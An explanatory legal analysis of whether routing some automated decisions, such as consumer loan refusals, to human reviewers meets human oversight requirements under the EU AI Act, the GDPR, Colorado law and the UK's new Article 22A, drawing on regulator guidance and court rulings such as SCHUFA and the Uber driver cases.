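# Does escalating cases to a human reviewer satisfy human oversight requirements in AI regulation?

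## What escalation is and what the law asks of human oversight

Escalation means that an AI system handles cases itself but passes some to a person under set conditions. Organisations use it when loan applications, insurance claims or benefit claims arrive faster than staff can read them. Many also say that the staff who review the escalated cases provide the human oversight that AI regulation requires. Whether they are right depends on how the escalation works and which legal duty is at issue.

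Human oversight has several competing definitions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The least demanding kind of effective oversight in this framework is handover, where a person takes over once the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, because a person must spot a wrong output and decide whether to override it. Escalation provides handover by definition, but it provides error detection only if reviewers look for mistakes, and only in the cases that reach them.

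### The parts of an escalation arrangement

An escalation arrangement begins with a trigger, the rule that decides which cases go to a person. The trigger may be low confidence (a score that the system attaches to its own output), a large sum at stake, or a complaint. Escalated cases wait in a queue, and its length and staffing determine how many minutes each case gets. The reviewer needs the power to override, which means both the authority to change the outcome and a working means of doing so. According to Gaube and colleagues, the overseer must also understand enough to recognise when intervention is needed. Finally, the arrangement needs a record of what the system proposed, what information the reviewer had, and what the reviewer decided. Without this record, an auditor has little evidence of whether the reviewer considered a case before approving it.

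Suppose a lender's system processes 10,000 consumer loan applications a month. It approves or refuses 9,000 of them without anyone reading the file. The 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores go to the lender's credit officers, and no decision goes out on them until an officer has acted. Over 21 working days, that is about 48 files a day.

This lender uses a quota, escalating the lowest-scoring tenth of applications whatever their scores. This keeps the officers' workload steady, but the score below which an application reaches a person changes with each month's mix of applicants. A fixed cut-off would keep that score constant, but officers would have more applications to review in months when more applicants score low.

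Two measures describe how well such an arrangement catches mistakes. Trigger recall is the share of the system's errors that the trigger sends to a person. The detection rate is the share of those errors that reviewers notice and correct. The two can differ widely. Even careful credit officers cannot correct a wrongful refusal that the system issued with high confidence, because they never see the file.

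### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight commonly distinguish a human in the loop, who must act before each output takes effect, from a human on the loop, who watches a running system and can step in but doesn't have to act for an output to take effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. If the person does nothing, a gate stops the process and no decision comes out, whereas a switch leaves the process running.

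Baum and Laux place the dividing line between two neighbouring steps of an older scale of automation levels. On the lower step, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves; on the next, it gives the person a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. This changes the person's role in kind, although on the scale it is only one more increment of automation. Both terms describe the person's position, not how well they fill it, so a clerk who must click "approve" on every file is in the loop even if they read none of them.

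Escalation as a whole fits neither definition. The lender's officers are not in the loop for the entire process, since 9,000 decisions a month go out without them. They are not simply on the loop either, since 1,000 applications wait until they act. Baum and Laux allow for such mixtures, because the answer depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. Their example is a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic. Similarly, the lender's process has a person in the loop for the escalated applications. For the rest, it has a person on the loop only if someone watches those decisions.

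What being on the loop would mean for those 9,000 depends on timing:

- An officer might follow the decisions as they come out, with the ability to stop one before it reaches the applicant. Holding the day's decisions for a check each evening has the same effect, since the check still comes before anything is final.
- An auditor might read a sample of issued decisions every week. Baum and Laux count this as being on the loop, but the correction works on the system's future behaviour. An applicant whom the system refused on Monday stays refused unless someone reopens the case.
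- Managers might set limits in advance, for instance by barring automatic refusals above a certain sum. For Baum and Laux this counts as human involvement in the running system only if people return to the limits and revise them in light of how the system performs. Otherwise it is ordinary design.

The trigger belongs under the last of these. The lender exercises control over all 10,000 applications beforehand by choosing which tenth a person will see. How well it exercises that control depends on whether anyone later checks the choice.

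The same employee can also hold both positions. A credit officer who clears the queue may be the person the lender expects to notice that the system has started to misjudge, say, applicants with irregular incomes. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, since the officer is part of the process and is also supposed to watch it from outside. They add that the combination invites automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. One remedy they propose is a separate overseer at another level of the organisation. Gaube and colleagues describe such levels in more detail: some staff correct single outputs as they appear, others study the system's behaviour across many cases and retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. The lender's queue covers only the correction of single outputs, and only for a tenth of the applications.

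### Three jobs for human review in law

Human review does three different jobs in law, and an organisation that has secured one of them may still lack the others.

Human oversight can be a design requirement. The main example is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties grow with the risk that a system poses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The duty concerns the system itself and arises before anyone uses it.

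Meaningful human review can also take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Baum and Laux report that this phrase is widely read as calling for a human in the loop. A decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, and meaningful involvement means review by someone with the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome. The restriction applies to each decision separately, and the lender can name a reviewing officer for each of the 1,000 escalated applications but not for the other 9,000.

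The remaining role of human oversight is to provide a remedy after the decision. In Colorado, consumers have a right to request meaningful human review after an automated system makes a consequential decision against them, according to the bill summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law covers lending, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). Because the applicant's request is the escalation trigger, this process could lead to human review of any refusal among the 9,000, but never of a mistaken approval that the borrower is content with.

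### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

The AI Act's human oversight duty applies only to high-risk AI systems, which are subject to the Act's strictest design and use duties. These systems are lawful if they meet the Act's requirements. A system can qualify as high-risk either as part of a regulated product or as a stand-alone system with a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex lists specific uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

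The lender's system is high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's trade body, adds that the category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The category also covers only assessments of natural persons, so a tool that assesses only companies, from their balance sheets and financial statements, falls outside it under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

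An organisation cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding human reviewers. Under the draft guidelines, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and human involvement "has no effect" on it. Systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, or that improve work a person has already completed, are exempt unless they profile people, but a provider cannot obtain this exemption simply by requiring human involvement. The European Commission also treats several AI components as a single system when they jointly shape a decision about an individual. Under that approach, the lender could not present its scoring model and an AI module that sorts applications for review as two harmless tools. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the guidelines as not strictly binding but likely to influence regulators.

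The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. If the lender buys its system from a software company, the software company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. If the lender builds the system for its own use, it is both. The distinction matters because providers and deployers usually control different parts of escalation. A software company can build the confidence score and the override button, but the lender decides how many officers to employ and how long they may spend on a file.

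### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the lender's, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, gives the same dates, which were still in place in early December.

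Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard, written by standards bodies at the Commission's request, that turns a law's requirements into technical ones. Under the AI Act, a system that conforms to one is presumed to comply with the matching requirements. The European bodies responsible missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By the time of the European Parliament update, they had published only one standard, on quality management for providers, so there was no harmonised standard on human oversight. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027. The version that Parliament and Council adopted sets fixed dates instead, as Leaseurope recounts.

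According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm briefing, the duties will apply to a stand-alone system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private lender that installs a system in the autumn of 2027 and makes no substantial changes to it could run it for years without coming under Article 14.

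The other two human review duties have different start dates. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions has applied since 2018. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's new rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A lender active in both Europe and Colorado will therefore face two of the three duties almost a year before the third begins.

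### Three views of whether escalation is enough

Some argue that escalation can satisfy the law if it is proportionate to the risk. On their system-level reading, an organisation must oversee the system as a whole, so not every case needs a reviewer.

A stricter view is that a person must take part in every significant decision. On this per-decision reading, the lender must involve a person in each of its 9,000 unreviewed decisions.

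Sceptics argue that oversight mandates, on either reading, require more than people can deliver. They think reviewers miss too many errors and defer to the machine too readily to provide the protection lawmakers expect.

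## The view that escalation is enough if it fits the risk

Supporters of the system-level reading hold that a lender can send only a tenth of its applications to credit officers and still comply with the AI Act, as long as its oversight as a whole matches the risk. They argue partly that officers can give each file more attention when they review fewer. Suppose four officers share the lender's 48 escalated files a day. In an eight-hour day, they have 40 minutes for each file. If they had to decide every application, about 476 a day, they would have about four minutes for each. Careful review of the doubtful cases may well protect applicants better than a quick look at all of them. Whether the Act permits a lender to review only the doubtful cases depends on Article 14.

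### The wording of Article 14

Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The paragraph requires oversight of the system and does not mention individual decisions. The Act's preamble supports this reading. Under *Recital 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people should be able to oversee how a system functions, ensure that it is used as intended, and address its impacts over its lifecycle. Someone could do all of this without approving each output, but not by reading only the cases that a trigger selects.

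The purpose of oversight under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives particular weight to risks that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, and it covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. For the lender, the persisting risks include mistakes that testing did not remove, some of which will carry high confidence scores. A foreseeable misuse might be using a model built for salaried customers to assess self-employed ones. Officers who see only files with low confidence scores may never notice this misuse.

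Article 14(3) is the main basis for the system-level reading. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The requirement that measures be commensurate would have little effect if the Act required a person to approve every output of every high-risk system.

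But the same sentence can also call for more oversight. The lender's system issues 9,000 decisions a month on its own, which is a high level of autonomy, and a wrongful refusal can cost someone a home. Anyone arguing from proportionality therefore has to show that the lender's oversight of those 9,000 decisions is strong enough, which thorough review of the other 1,000 does not establish.

Two details in Article 14(4) also suggest that the drafters had automated decisions in mind. The paragraph mentions automation bias "in particular" for systems that provide recommendations for human decisions, which implies that some high-risk systems do something else. It also requires that overseers be able to "reverse" an output as well as override it, and an output can only be reversed after it has taken effect.

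### The five abilities, and the cases nobody escalates

Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The lender's queue supports some of these better than others.

| Ability | In the 1,000 escalated applications | In the other 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Officers learn how it handles doubtful cases | Nobody learns anything unless the lender examines these decisions separately |
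| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training can prepare officers who see the system's proposal | Managers may assume that a confident decision is a correct one |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Officers can compare the score with the file | Whoever monitors decisions or handles complaints needs this skill |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Officers can change the outcome before it takes effect | Staff can act only if they find the decision and can reopen it |
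| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or stop it | Refusing to follow one score leaves the system running | Someone needs the authority and a working procedure to halt it |

Monitoring is the largest gap. Suppose that after a software update the system begins to refuse freelancers with high confidence, so none of these refusals reaches an officer. Because the lender escalates a fixed tenth of applications, the queue stays at 1,000 a month and looks normal. With a fixed confidence cut-off, the number of escalated files might have dropped noticeably. Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but this update would have caused all three where the officers could not see them.

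The lender could close much of this gap without having a person review every decision. Officers could read a random sample of 200 of the 9,000 unreviewed applications each month, which would take about four days at the queue's usual pace. If 2 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the sample would contain about four errors, rising to about twelve if the error rate tripled. The lender could also compare refusal rates between groups of applicants, which would quickly reveal the freelancers' problem.

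A lender could perhaps argue that this kind of monitoring is not "appropriate and proportionate" for a system with trivial effects. The argument is weak for consumer credit, because the lender can't know whether its trigger escalates the right cases without some check on the decisions that weren't escalated. The phrase more plausibly affects how large the sample of those decisions should be and how often someone should read it.

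Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". On a strict reading, an officer must have a real opportunity to intervene in each of the 9,000 cases. On a looser reading, the system only has to make intervention possible when someone has reason to look, for instance after a complaint. The looser reading fits the words better, because the paragraph requires that people be "enabled" to act, not that they consider acting each time. Even on that reading, the lender's staff must be able to retrieve and change a decision that never entered the review queue.

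### The two-person rule for biometric identification

Article 14(5) is the only part of the article that requires people to confirm individual results. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

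Escalating only the least certain matches isn't enough here. A stadium operator might lawfully use cameras to look for banned spectators and get 50 matches at one game. If its system sends the five least certain matches to two guards and automatically turns away the other 45 people, the operator breaks the rule 45 times. Both guards must check every match the stadium acts on. They don't have to check the thousands of faces that produced no match, so even under this rule, banned spectators the system misses go unreviewed.

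The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law treats the two-person requirement as disproportionate for the use in question. It lifts only that requirement, so a border agency using it must still have a system that people can effectively oversee under the rest of Article 14.

Article 14(5) gives supporters of the system-level reading a strong argument. It shows that the legislators knew how to prohibit any action until a person has confirmed the result, and they did so for one category of system, which does not include credit scoring. Someone who favours the per-decision reading could answer that Article 14(5) raises the number of reviewers from one to two, and so assumes that one is the normal minimum. But the paragraph describes its rule as required "in addition", and no earlier paragraph requires one reviewer per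 decision. Article 14 therefore supports the system-level reading better, though other laws may still require a person to take part in the decision.

### What the deployer has to add

Article 14 mainly governs how the provider builds and supplies the system, while Article 26 covers what the lender does. A software company could meet Article 14 by selling a system with clear explanations, a monitoring dashboard and a stop function, even if the lender's staff never opened the dashboard.

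*Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), by the German technical association VDE, summarises Article 26(2) as requiring deployers to designate people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system's operation. According to VDE, Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, carry out the oversight measures, ensure that the input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

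Checking the review queue alone does not show whether an escalation arrangement meets these duties. A credit officer may have full authority over a loan but none over the scoring system. If the officer notices a pattern of bad refusals but can correct only their own files, the lender still needs someone to oversee the system. The duty to suspend use also requires someone to watch for malfunctions, because otherwise nobody could suspend the system in time.

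The duty to follow instructions also limits the lender's freedom to set its own trigger for escalation. Suppose the software company's instructions require human review of every application that scores below 0.70. In most months, escalating the lowest-scoring tenth might cover all of them. But in a month with many marginal applicants, 1,400 applications might score below 0.70, and a lender with a fixed budget for reviewing only 1,000 would leave 400 without the required review.

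### Whether an overseer should be on the loop

Baum and Laux give the system-level reading a theoretical basis. They describe oversight as supervising a running process from outside and stepping in when necessary. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor operations, is in a position to do so, and can intervene to reduce the system's risks substantially. Such a person does not have to take part in every decision. A clerk who must approve each file is part of the process that needs overseeing, and having to click "approve" does not prepare the clerk to judge how well the process works.

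They also compare the AI Act with the GDPR. As worded, the test in Article 22 of the GDPR is whether a person was present in the decision chain, whereas the test in Article 14 of the AI Act is whether an overseer was effective. They conclude that a well-implemented human-on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than the human in the loop that Article 22 appears to require.

This conclusion rests on comparing good oversight of a system with poor review of individual cases. A credit officer who reads every file properly can stop a wrongful refusal before the applicant hears of it, which an auditor reading last week's decisions can't do. The two laws also differ less if Article 22 requires meaningful involvement, because a clerk who approves unread files would then satisfy neither. The argument does show that putting a person in every decision doesn't guarantee protection, but not that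 someone watching the system would protect applicants better than a conscientious officer deciding each case.

Overseeing a system isn't easy, either. Baum and Laux cite Lisanne Bainbridge, who found in 1983 that automating a task often makes the remaining human work harder while giving people less practice at it. They also worry that overseers can lose their independence. For example, a clinician who oversees a warning system in intensive care may gradually come to recognise danger in the same patterns as its models do. A credit officer who has worked with the same score for years might judge borrowers much as the system does, and would then be badly placed to notice its mistakes.

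The theory also implies that organisations cannot rely on escalation alone. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, reviewing escalated cases puts the lender's officers in the loop but does not by itself make them overseers. A lender that uses the theory to defend 9,000 unreviewed decisions must therefore accept that reviewing the other 1,000 is not the oversight that Article 14 requires. It also needs someone to supervise the system, though that person can review escalated cases too.

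The argument's legal weight is uncertain because Baum and Laux aim to provide useful concepts rather than interpret the Act's own terms. They also leave open how much risk reduction is enough, which they call a difficult problem because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

### The Spanish supervisor's preference for case-by-case validation

The clearest official guidance against the lender is a practical guide to Article 14 from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency. The guide grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. It isn't legally binding, and AESIA intended to update it after the Digital Omnibus became law.

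AESIA distinguishes three levels of control. A human in command has ultimate responsibility for the system and its critical decisions, and this level always applies. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because errors could affect people's fundamental rights in ways that are hard to reverse.

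One of the guide's two worked examples resembles the lender's situation. A public authority uses a system that proposes how much financial aid each family should receive. AESIA concludes that an official must validate every amount against the family's economic and social information, because the system only makes proposals, with no need for an immediate answer, and the final decision has a serious impact on the family. A consumer loan decision can usually wait a day too, and a refusal can also do serious harm. An authority that took AESIA's approach would probably object to the lender's 9,000 automatic decisions.

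AESIA and Baum and Laux disagree partly over what "human on the loop" means. AESIA uses the term for a person who intervenes after the system has acted. Baum and Laux also include people who watch decisions and can stop them before they take effect. If the lender held each day's decisions until the evening and let an officer stop any of them, AESIA's concern about irreversible harm would be weaker, but the agency would still prefer that a person validate each decision.

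Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA qualifies its recommendation by acknowledging that human intervention in every decision cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It also accepts that an organisation with less human control needs more demanding verification and governance, which is close to the proportionality argument for escalation. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy and must document and be able to explain that choice. At any level, the system must have a way to shut down immediately and must record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

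AESIA also recommends a "forced error" mode, which makes deliberate mistakes to test whether a deployer's staff catch them. In the aid example, the system might propose an amount that does not fit the family's income, and the official should mark it as wrong and enter the right range. The provider supplies this mode for test environments only, because a planted mistake in live operation could become a real one. Deployers use it before launch and in later training. The test measures how reviewers respond to the files they see, so it would not help the lender find errors in cases that its trigger never escalates.

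AESIA's preference does not rule out the system-level reading, because the guide is not binding and Article 14 contains no general rule requiring case-by-case approval. But it shows how a national supervisor may approach a high-risk system that makes individual decisions about people. A lender operating in Spain would need a documented reason for departing from AESIA's preference.

### A draft European standard on oversight

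A more detailed answer may come from a harmonised standard that is still in draft. Human oversight was originally one topic in a broader draft on logging and transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had sent the Commission its final version of that draft. By the summer, human oversight had become a separate document, prEN 18229-3.

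DIN, the German standards body, released the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The scope statement in *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the document as a source of requirements and guidance for any sector. The document is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore affect a lender that only buys its system largely through the provider's instructions.

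The contents list available from DIN names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Escalation looks most like alert-triggered intervention. The risk management section includes clauses on reaction time, overload and conflict, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Other headings cover testing for automation bias, residual risk in measures the deployer carries out, and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output.

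Some supporters of escalation may find this list encouraging, since its drafters evidently considered forms of oversight other than approving every decision. But the headings alone do not show whether a provider may choose a single category or has to combine them, or which conditions an alert must meet. The clause on systems where real-time intervention is infeasible might permit another form of control, or it might restrict what those systems may do. Settling these questions would require the text of the requirements under the headings, which could change after the enquiry.

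The oversight standard was still being developed when the European Parliament updated its briefing on 21 October, two weeks after the German comment period closed. This stage can be uncertain, as it was for the quality management standard. National standards bodies did not give its draft enough support in an enquiry that ended in January 2026, and ETUC counted 1,288 comments on it, but the standard still appeared in October, about nine months later. If the oversight draft took as long, it would be ready in the summer of 2027, a few months before the duties for the lender's system begin.

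The final text might also come sooner and with fewer corrections. The two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, under which they can publish a draft after a positive enquiry without a further formal vote. They would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If this measure applies to the oversight draft, objections to its treatment of escalation might not change the first edition.

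### Human involvement does not remove high-risk status

Adding human reviewers does not take a system out of the high-risk class, even when the escalation arrangement is well designed. The law firm Arthur Cox describes human oversight under the Commission's draft classification guidelines of May 2026 as a condition of complying with the high-risk rules.

Human involvement can still matter to the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers some systems that have a purpose listed in Annex III but pose no significant risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an article on a law blog, sets out its four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

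- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of an activity that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless there is proper human review;
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under the draft, these conditions are narrow and the list is exhaustive. What people do during deployment can be evidence that the system has one of these limited roles. Data Protection Report describes a tool that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter has already defined the tasks and the necessary qualifications, the tool may be performing a narrow procedural task. If the tool works out the qualifications itself from a general description, it falls outside that condition. The recruiter has to do the substantive work before the tool starts, so approving the tool's own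 list of qualifications afterwards would not make its task procedural.

The lender's credit officers review a minority of applications, only after the system has assessed them, and the system decides the rest. This does not show that the system's role is procedural or preparatory. Even if it were, the exemption would not cover a system that profiles people, and one that scores individual borrowers on their personal circumstances almost certainly does.

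A tool that only copied figures from payslips into a form, and left officers to assess every application themselves, would be much more likely to qualify for the exemption. Its provider would still have to document why the exemption applied and register the system in the EU database.

These guidelines are provisional. The consultation on them ran until 23 June 2026, and the European Commission's website still presents the 19 May text as a draft. Even a final version would leave the authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines also cover only whether a system is high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how providers and deployers should meet the high-risk requirements, where it could address whether escalation satisfies Article 14.

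## The view that a person must take part in every significant decision

Supporters of the per-decision reading rely mainly on data protection law, because Article 22 of the GDPR applies to each decision separately. An applicant refused by the lender's system gains nothing from the 40 minutes an officer spends on someone else's file.

Supporters of this view also argue from principle that a profiling system puts a person in a category and applies general assumptions about that category, without anyone establishing that they are true of that person. In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the Dutch government on automated tax processing, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) gives this as the reason profiling is sensitive. Its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives examples of what a person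 might notice. A misplaced comma can make an ordinary sum look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. A confidence trigger might miss both, since a system can assign high confidence to a figure that someone typed wrongly. The authority also accepts that reviewers have biases, so adding a person does not always improve a decision.

### What Article 22 restricts

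Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Its leading interpretation is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment. The Court set out three conditions, all of which must hold before the article applies:

- there is a decision;
- it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling;
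- it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The lender's automatic refusals meet all three. The GDPR's preamble uses the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The lender therefore can't treat the 9,000 unreviewed decisions as lawful just because no one has complained.

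Article 22 probably covers approvals too. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes the view that the article can still apply when the outcome is favourable, because the test is whether that type of decision can significantly affect people. If the lender approved loans automatically and sent every proposed refusal to an officer, it would protect the applicants with most to lose, but on this view the automatic approvals would still need a legal basis under Article 22.

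### Token involvement

Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, prevent a lender from escaping Article 22 by having someone click "approve" on each decision. As Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes them, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must also consider all the relevant data, which may include information the system did not have.

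The Dutch draft describes how a reviewer's involvement can become token even when they have formal authority. Polish employment offices gave staff a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change they made to a jobseeker's profile. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to justify them. Staff rarely overrode the algorithm. A lender could cause the same problem by requiring officers to write a justification only when they depart from the score.

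The draft sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but under the draft, involvement counts as less meaningful the less time a reviewer has. Checking a finished output also counts as weaker than involvement earlier in the process, though a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be enough.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published its final guidance on 23 July 2025. The guidance calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, training, and monitoring through measures such as override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), states that a decision with significant human intervention falls outside Article 22.

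Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that organisations asked during the consultation what counts as a "decision" and when one affects somebody significantly. The press release confirms that the final guidance leaves both questions unanswered. One respondent also suggested that organisations write down what a reviewer can do when in doubt about the algorithm. For the lender, this would add a second stage of escalation, from the credit officer to someone who knows the model better.

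### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. A bank refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

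The CJEU rejected this division of roles and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the banks drew strongly on the score, producing it already affected the applicant significantly and was itself an automated decision.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not have that information. Treating the score as preparation would let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

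Supporters of the per-decision reading can use this judgment against token review. According to a paper from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the judgment applies even where a person takes the final decision, if the outcome depends mainly on the score. It could then also apply to the lender's 1,000 escalated applications. Suppose the officers have the full file and 40 minutes for each application, but in 995 of them issue the outcome the system proposed. The system might be very accurate, or the officers might be treating the score as the answer. The lender would need evidence of how the officers reached their conclusions, such as notes that refer to documents the system did not use.

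The judgment does not settle this, however. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observes, the Court relied on the referring court's factual finding about how banks behaved, so a lender whose officers often depart from the score is in a different position. The gap in protection also arose because two companies were involved. When one lender calculates the score and decides on the loan, the applicant can demand an explanation from it. A court might still extend the reasoning to such a lender, but it would have less need to.

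The judgment applies more directly if the lender buys its scores from an outside agency and nearly always follows them. The agency then needs its own legal basis under Article 22. Hiring more credit officers would not change this unless they relied less on the score.

### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of that ruling, Uber sent the drivers a notice, nobody spoke to them, and they lost a significant part of their income.

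Uber argued that people had reviewed each case. It said that after its software flagged possible fraud, one or more members of a risk team in Kraków investigated manually. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had provided no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the outcome as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

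Uber's process was a form of escalation in which software selected suspicious accounts and people were supposed to decide what to do about them. Uber lost because it could not show that the reviewers had considered the accounts they received, not because some accounts never reached a reviewer. The lender could therefore fail on its 1,000 escalated applications if its records contain only an officer's name and the time of a click.

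WageIndicator reports that the ruling against Ola concerned, among other things, a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes from the rulings that automated decisions can significantly affect drivers by changing how much work and income they get, especially when such decisions recur. It also notes that some of the accusations could have led to drivers losing their taxi licences.

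The drivers in these cases wanted to know how the algorithms worked, and the court largely granted their requests, according to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Whether a decision was solely automated mattered because people have a right to an explanation of such decisions. Because the cases were about information, they do not establish that a company must reinstate a driver whose case nobody properly reviewed. In October 2023, a lower court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each additional day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, a drivers' union that backed the case.

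### The UK's Article 22A and the draft guidance

The UK has written meaningful human involvement into its legislation. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

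The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. Its section on scope, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), contains the clearest official support for the per-decision reading. For involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
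- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria "every time they make a decision about a person". It rejects occasional spot checks because the decisions that go unchecked have no meaningful human involvement. Under the per-decision reading, escalation fails for the same reason. The organisation should also keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

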